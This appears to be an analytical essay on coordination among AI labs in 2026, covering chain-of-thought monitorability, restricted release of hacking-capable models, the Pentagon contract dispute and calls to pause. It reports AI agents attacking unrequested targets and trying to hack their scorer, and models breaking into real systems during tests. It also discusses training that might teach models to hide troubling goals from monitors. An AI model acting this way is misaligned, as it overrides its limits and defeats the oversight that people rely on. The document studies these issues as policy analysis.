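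OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Redwood saw a draft of the disclosure and mostly agreed. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, it judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern. It estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training had taught the models not to mention troubling goals. It also warned that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. The scale of the training, an important fact, is a commercial secret, so even a detailed disclosure requires a good deal of trust.

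Hidden lapses can also affect later models. Labs train new models partly on text written by older ones, so a new model may pick up misleading habits of reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and that later models have learned from a chain of transcripts going back to those early ones.

Rivals responded to these disclosures even less than they had to the missing cards. No lab is known to have relaxed its practice because another admitted a mistake. OpenAI's disclosure came about a month after Anthropic's, so Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to look for mistakes or to publish them, though OpenAI might have built its check anyway. If Anthropic's example did help, it led to more openness, which a trigger strategy would not produce.

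Labs have poor incentives to self-report. Redwood thanked Anthropic for its openness, but it also published an essay whose title accused the company of inadequate processes. A lab that never checks its training has nothing to disclose and avoids such criticism. A lab also controls the detection lag, since rivals learn what happened in training only when it decides to tell them. Hidden internal models create the same difficulty, but they tend to become public when the lab releases them.

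SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't require developers to disclose how they treat reasoning in training. A lab therefore takes less legal risk by saying nothing about this than by making a careless promise.

### The alarm over Astra

Labs gained little from their accidental lapses. In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that part of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, repeated some of its internal steps without writing anything down in between. Such designs make reasoning harder to read, but Kahn reports that they can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A saving that large would tempt any lab, and it would continue for as long as the lab used the design.

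Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. According to TNW, he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Rivals who wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning might abandon it too, so the practice could collapse without anyone having cheated. Price wars in Green and Porter's model also start without cheating, although the firms in the model know that nobody has cheated, which the labs would not know.

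Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI stopped there, others might not.

Outsiders could see that Astra was harder to monitor, but not why. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood noted that it appeared to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety disclosures that the model was harder to monitor, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026). But Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to design.

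*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, later found support for both explanations. It reports that models get better at reasoning without writing it out when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and also after some design changes. A rival who saw only Astra's results could not tell whether OpenAI had chosen a riskier design or just trained a stronger model.

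Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their models' designs allow, and has developed a measure of this from earlier work at Google DeepMind. Labs could then compare their figures, much as petrol sellers in Perth could compare published prices. But each lab would calculate its own figure, so the others would have to trust it.

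Readable reasoning is also becoming less valuable to the labs that preserve it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that visible reasoning is becoming less informative as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI models. Some of the decline has been faster than they expected. Labs need to be more patient to sustain joint restraint when they gain less from it. In the first section's example, if the value of both labs keeping a practice falls from 10 to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, the discount factor they need rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

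## Holding a model back from release: chatbots in 2022 and hacking-capable models in 2026

A lab loses sales when it holds back a finished model, whereas it gives up very little by publishing a safety report. Rivals can also see at once when a lab stops holding back. By 2022 Google and Anthropic each had a capable chatbot that they had not released, and both released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model that was unusually good at hacking. Other labs also restricted some of their models, but partly because the US government intervened.

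### GPT-2 and a limit that others copied

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cites concern about malicious uses as the reason. OpenAI first released a small version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) calls this staged release and explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

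Other developers copied staged release. OpenAI said that the software company Hugging Face and the researchers behind a similar model called Grover had explicitly adopted it. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The largest model already public gave everyone an obvious place to stop, even though Schelling thought that limits of degree, such as size, make poor tacit limits.

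This kind of limit rises whenever somebody releases a larger model, and other groups had done so by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The restraint wasn't entirely tacit, since OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Restraint was also easier in 2019 because such models could earn little money.

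### The chatbots that stayed in the lab

Google presented its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, and over the next year and a half let outsiders try only limited demonstrations. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic launched Claude. Anthropic said it launched Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had become smaller.

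There is little sign that Google or Anthropic had been counting on the others to hold back, even though both stopped holding back soon after a rival did, which by the first section's tests looks like tacit coordination. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that December that wrong answers from a chatbot would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Anthropic didn't want to speed up AI progress by showing what was possible. Once ChatGPT had shown it, Google had more to lose by waiting and Anthropic had less reason to wait. Each could change its mind without wanting to punish OpenAI or even thinking that OpenAI had broken a rule.

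The earlier restraint is therefore better described as two companies being cautious separately. Both companies' caution depended on what was already public. Some people who spoke to Anthropic's leaders at the time understood that it would never release a model ahead of the public frontier. A rule like that lasts only as long as the least cautious lab holds back. If three labs each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing in any month, the chance that none has released after a year is 0.95³⁶, or 16 per cent.

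### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

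Eleven outside partners, including Google, joined at the launch, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release equally capable ones once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It also invited other AI companies to help set industry standards.

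*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

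Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit that the company was giving away. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likened the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's warning was marketing, because a warning about a product's power also advertises it. But AISI's results support the warning, and Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

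### Two ways to limit access

The table shows who could use the main hacking-capable models of the following months, and why.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms and researchers | OpenAI |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | – |
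| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | – |
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody at first; some US organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Commerce Department |
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Anyone, by download | – |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies at first | White House request |
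| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Google |
| Summer | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Anyone, by download | – |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Download delayed by two weeks | Z.ai |

OpenAI was planning a restricted release too early to have copied Anthropic's. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a few companies, to be released through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Three days later, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic wasn't the only lab considering such a strategy. The labs had reached a similar level of hacking ability at about the same time, as they had with biology in 2025.

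A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme and offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model modified to refuse fewer security requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls this a direct response to Anthropic. The timing fits, and Anthropic's announcement may have brought the expansion forward, but the programme already existed.

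OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to deciding "centrally" who gets to defend themselves, and says OpenAI would rather verify the identities of thousands of people. This reads like a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list, though the document never mentions Anthropic.

The two companies' approaches diverged further in late April. About two weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, though it was nearly as good at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested did equally well, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

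OpenAI relied on safeguards instead. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with requests to exploit a known software flaw. By default, the public model refuses to write the attack and offers defensive help. If the user is a verified defender, the same model writes the attack code for a demonstration but won't run it against a live target. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version with restricted access, will run the attack. OpenAI describes this version as more permissive than the public one but not much more capable.

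Anthropic had limited who could use its model, while OpenAI let everyone use its model but limited who could use it for risky security work. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after GPT-5.5 came out, whereas under a trigger strategy it would have released the model in response. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access.

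A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This was much closer to OpenAI's approach. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release such models once its safeguards were ready, so competition may have affected only the release date.

Google also restricted access to a specialised version while keeping its general models on sale. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, say that limited access will give defenders "a head start", much as Anthropic had argued, though they don't mention Anthropic's decision. They say they left rivals' newer models out of one comparison because those models' safeguards made them refuse the tasks. A lab can therefore check whether a rival's public model has safeguards by trying it, whereas it has to wait for the rival to disclose lapses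 in training.

There is less public evidence on Meta and xAI. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached a high-risk threshold, possibly the one for cybersecurity, before its release in July. xAI published no safety report on Grok 4.5, so outsiders couldn't learn from the company how well the model could hack.

### The government as gatekeeper

Anthropic's announcement also alarmed Washington and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper for the industry. The White House seems to have influenced access to Mythos Preview well before it issued any order. Claw Times, a minor site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says officials opposed giving the model to more organisations, partly because extra demand might interfere with the government's own use. Anthropic's slow expansion of access may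 therefore not have been entirely its own choice.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied.

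Two weeks later the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards first, so inadequate safeguards were probably part of the complaint. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the letter. An unpublished order is a poor focal point because other labs can't tell what standard they would have to meet.

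OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the limit, and that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

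Without the request, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.6 the way it had released GPT-5.5. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that OpenAI accepted it as the best route to a wide release within weeks. The Information noted the resemblance to Anthropic's approach, and someone who saw only the access rules might have counted GPT-5.6 as another case of a lab following Anthropic's example.

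As Fortune (2026) observed, OpenAI called its limit voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The government had not ordered it, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. That month, President Trump had also signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

These interventions may discourage labs from being candid about risks. Anthropic had done more than any rival to publicise how dangerous its model could be, and its models were the ones the government shut down. Other labs could conclude that saying less is safer, though the request to OpenAI suggests that staying quiet would not have prevented government intervention for long.

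### Models that anyone can download

The day after the Commerce Department's letter, the Chinese lab Z.ai publicly released the weights of GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that it roughly matched Claude at finding certain kinds of flaw. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers AISI's broader tests, puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also warns that a developer can't withdraw or monitor a model once its weights are public, and that users can strip out its safeguards.

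In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of attacks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while those American models did so in about 20. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

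Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete the network attack. By the end of the summer, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that sometimes completed it.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test and strengthen its controls. American orders did not cover Z.ai, and Tech Policy Press wrote in August that the risk of cyberattacks had not yet led Beijing to stop open releases. This makes the delay some of the better evidence that Anthropic's practice spread by example. The evidence is still weak, since a company might spend two weeks on extra tests regardless of what its rivals had done.

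### Why restraint cost less in 2026

Google and Anthropic earned nothing from the chatbots they held back in 2022, but Anthropic could sell Mythos Preview to the organisations it had selected. After using up their free credit, these organisations would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for the most powerful version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic could therefore earn the same revenue from less than a quarter of the use, although a larger model probably costs more to run.

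This changes the incentives in the first section's table, where a lab that holds back alone earns 2 and one that releases alongside its rival earns 6. If restricted sales raised the payoff for holding back alone from 2 to 7, a lab would do better to keep its model restricted even after a rival had released its own. That fits Anthropic's conduct in the weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Like an unconditional commitment to safety, though, such restraint doesn't deter a rival from releasing.

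Labs also had less to gain from releasing first in 2026 than in 2022. ChatGPT opened a new consumer market and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. By April 2026 Anthropic was already selling other models to the public, and many of the customers who most wanted a hacking-capable model were security teams that it could serve under restrictions. A lab that expected the release to decide the market would have been much more tempted to release first.

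The harm was also easier to define in 2026. In 2022 the worries ranged from false answers to a faster race among labs, and it was hard to say what waiting a few more months would achieve. The 2026 delay gave defenders time to find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

After a software flaw is found, someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the risks began to materialise with a wave of critical disclosures in October, and thinks that patching has sped up out of public view.

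Rivals caught up quickly in both periods, but this weakened the case for restraint more in 2022. Once one good chatbot was public, holding back another protected almost nobody. In 2026, a few months' lead over attackers was useful even if it was certain to end. Just Security argues that restricting Mythos could only gain time, and notes that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to it through one of Anthropic's vendors.

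By December the labs were no longer withholding models as capable as Mythos Preview. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated attack AISI had built. Since October Anthropic has offered verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocked requests, much as OpenAI does. Both labs now sell powerful models with safeguards to everyone and reserve the most permissive versions for people they have checked. They lose far fewer sales this way than by withholding a model, so they should find it easier to keep up. But it protects the public only if attackers can't get round the safeguards.

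## The Pentagon dispute: when a large customer rewards the lab that deviates

In June 2026 the US government held back AI models that it considered dangerous, but four months earlier it had demanded that Anthropic lift two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that it would exclude the company from its supply chain. OpenAI reached a deal with the department the same day. In the cases so far, labs mostly had to consider how other labs would react, but here a customer was powerful enough to change how much a lab gained or lost by showing restraint.

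### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

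That autumn, while discussing a new platform for Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

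Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

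Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row* reports that no American company had publicly received this designation before. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

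### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic has the first two as well. OpenAI published part of the contract, though not its value, so readers can compare the terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
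|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Uses that Anthropic's policy permits | "All lawful purposes" |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
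| **Ability to check** | None; Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's wording is weaker. Its announcement rules out autonomous weapons altogether, but the contract does so only where another rule already requires human control. The department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. That may be right, but the published clause on human control doesn't specify a date.

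OpenAI strengthened the contract's surveillance terms on 2 March. The new wording covers personal data that the government buys, and the department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the clause prohibits only deliberate surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

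OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic to enforce its terms. Anthropic relied on the department to keep its word, while OpenAI can watch for violations and end the contract if it finds one. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon connected to it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic lost the department as a customer that day.

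There is less evidence about Google and xAI. OpenAI wrote that "several other frontier labs" generally shared its red lines, without naming them. Hegseth's remark about the other vendors suggests that none of them had insisted on such limits. OpenAI and Hegseth each had a reason to describe the other labs as they did, and neither statement shows what Google or xAI accepted.

### Support from rivals' employees

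OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the appeals case. They acted in a personal capacity, like the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who had criticised xAI's missing safety report. In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

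This support put little pressure on the government as long as it could buy from someone else. In early March, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. OpenAI said it signed partly to calm the dispute, but its deal also promised the department a replacement for Claude, which made it easier to punish Anthropic. If OpenAI had refused to sign until the government dropped its threat, that would have helped Anthropic more than any brief.

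### The case against private limits on the military

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

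A Pentagon spokesman also said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the two limits would prevent nothing the military planned to do, but would let a company question the military's decisions during an operation. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon should then have found it easy to promise in the contract not to do these things.

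Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

This is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to defence. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* also calls the "all lawful use" term "highly unusual", which makes it harder to present Anthropic as the side that departed from normal practice.

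### Two courts, two laws

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court blocked the measures challenged there on 26 March. On 27 August, it ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not fit a 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

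The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which it read as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges wrote that the President and the Secretary of War should balance the competing risks.

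The majority worried that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. OpenAI does the same with its models, and it also kept the right to run and update filters on them during military use. If a supplier's control over its model were the main problem, the department should have found OpenAI's terms harder to accept than Anthropic's.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The California court thought it was punishing Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. The appeals judges concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations failed. If the California court is right, another lab might keep similar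 limits safely by staying quiet about them, but on the appeals court's account, the government would be penalizing the limits themselves.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

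### How a customer can make a practice impossible

In the original example, two labs each earn 10 a period while both keep a practice, a lone deviator earns 16 once, and both earn 6 after the collapse. Suppose a customer now intervenes in three ways. It pays a bonus of b to a lab in the period when it deviates alone. It pays c a period to each lab after both have dropped the practice. And it imposes a penalty of f a period on each lab while both keep it. Keeping the practice is worthwhile if

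(10−f)/(1−δ) ≥ 16 + b + (6+c)δ/(1−δ), and so δ ≥ (6+b+f)/(10+b−c).

| What the customer does | Both keep | Lone deviator | Both drop | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.6 |
| One-off bonus of 30 | 10 | 46 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Contracts worth 2 a period for any lab that drops the practice | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Penalty of 2 a period for keeping it | 8 | 16 | 6 | 0.8 |
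| The same contracts and penalty together | 8 | 18 | 8 | Impossible |
| Penalty of 4 a period for keeping it | 6 | 16 | 6 | Impossible |

A lab that is patient enough will keep to the practice however large a one-off bonus for deviating is, because it values the future more. But a bonus can easily be large enough that keeping to the practice would take more patience than labs are likely to have. Labs with a discount factor of 0.9 would deviate for any bonus above 30.

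Lasting rewards and penalties are more powerful. Once f and c add up to 4, the gap between 10 and 6, the labs earn no more by keeping the practice than they would after it collapsed. The threat of collapse then deters nobody, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain the practice.

The penalty probably mattered more in this dispute than the value of the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, and the government later narrowed the ban. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department told the court contractors could still use Claude for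 work unrelated to the military.

The table assumes that the customer would penalise both labs if both refused. The Pentagon might not have done so, because designating every frontier lab would have left it without a frontier model. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic more easily because he expected other labs to accept his terms. A penalty that hits only a lab holding out alone lowers the 2 that such a lab earns in the original example and leaves the 10 unchanged. The discount factor needed stays at 0.6, but a lab must be surer of its rival before it risks refusing. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 for a lone refusal raises the required confidence from 12 to 32 per cent. (The Defense Production Act would have been a threat even to labs that refused together.)

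Outsiders can also reward the lab that holds out. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it noted evidence that Anthropic had gained commercially from refusing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the court's example: Amodei told staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. Like the restricted sales of Mythos Preview, such gains can make it worthwhile for a lab to hold out alone. In the original example, the gains would have to exceed any penalty by more than 4 a period. Anthropic kept refusing, though its statements suggest that it would have done so even without the new customers.

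### Whether there was a shared limit to break

On 27 February, OpenAI arguably broke a common limit. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, but it accepted the "all lawful" wording within hours after Anthropic was punished for rejecting it. OpenAI says that the limits survived and that they were better enforced than Anthropic's had ever been.

The labs may also have had no shared practice. OpenAI had not taken on classified work before, because it did not think its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI was happy to leave the burden to Anthropic. A company that isn't selling to a customer gives up nothing by opposing some of the customer's possible uses, so OpenAI's earlier position is poor evidence of coordination.

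This last explanation fits best for the contract term. No other lab is known to have refused "all lawful uses" alongside Anthropic, so OpenAI had no joint refusal to abandon. The red lines themselves are better described as a common position that survived in a weaker form. Anthropic acted as if its limits were independent of OpenAI's. It kept them after OpenAI signed, whereas under a trigger strategy it would have dropped them and tried to win the customer back. OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret, because on 2 March it added to its surveillance limits while Anthropic was still negotiating with the department.

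OpenAI's limits may later face the same pressure. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent from the September ruling that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Schelling's bargainer could hold firm at 50 per cent but not at 49, because 50 is an obvious place to stop. A lab that has already agreed to "all lawful purposes" has no stopping place as obvious as that.

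## The 2026 calls to slow down and the antitrust suit that followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. Rivals coordinate more easily when they say clearly what they will do and on what conditions, but under American antitrust law the same statements can help prove that they agreed.

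### From an offer in June to a chorus in September

In June, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could design and build its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's main offer, which is that Anthropic expected to slow or pause its work if its closest rivals did the same and it could check that they had. The company thought a credible pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to take part, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. It argued that stopping alone would only change which lab was in the lead.

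The Future of Life Institute had already asked all labs in 2023 to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Events that summer made the danger less hypothetical. Ball writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was scoring them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*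 (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

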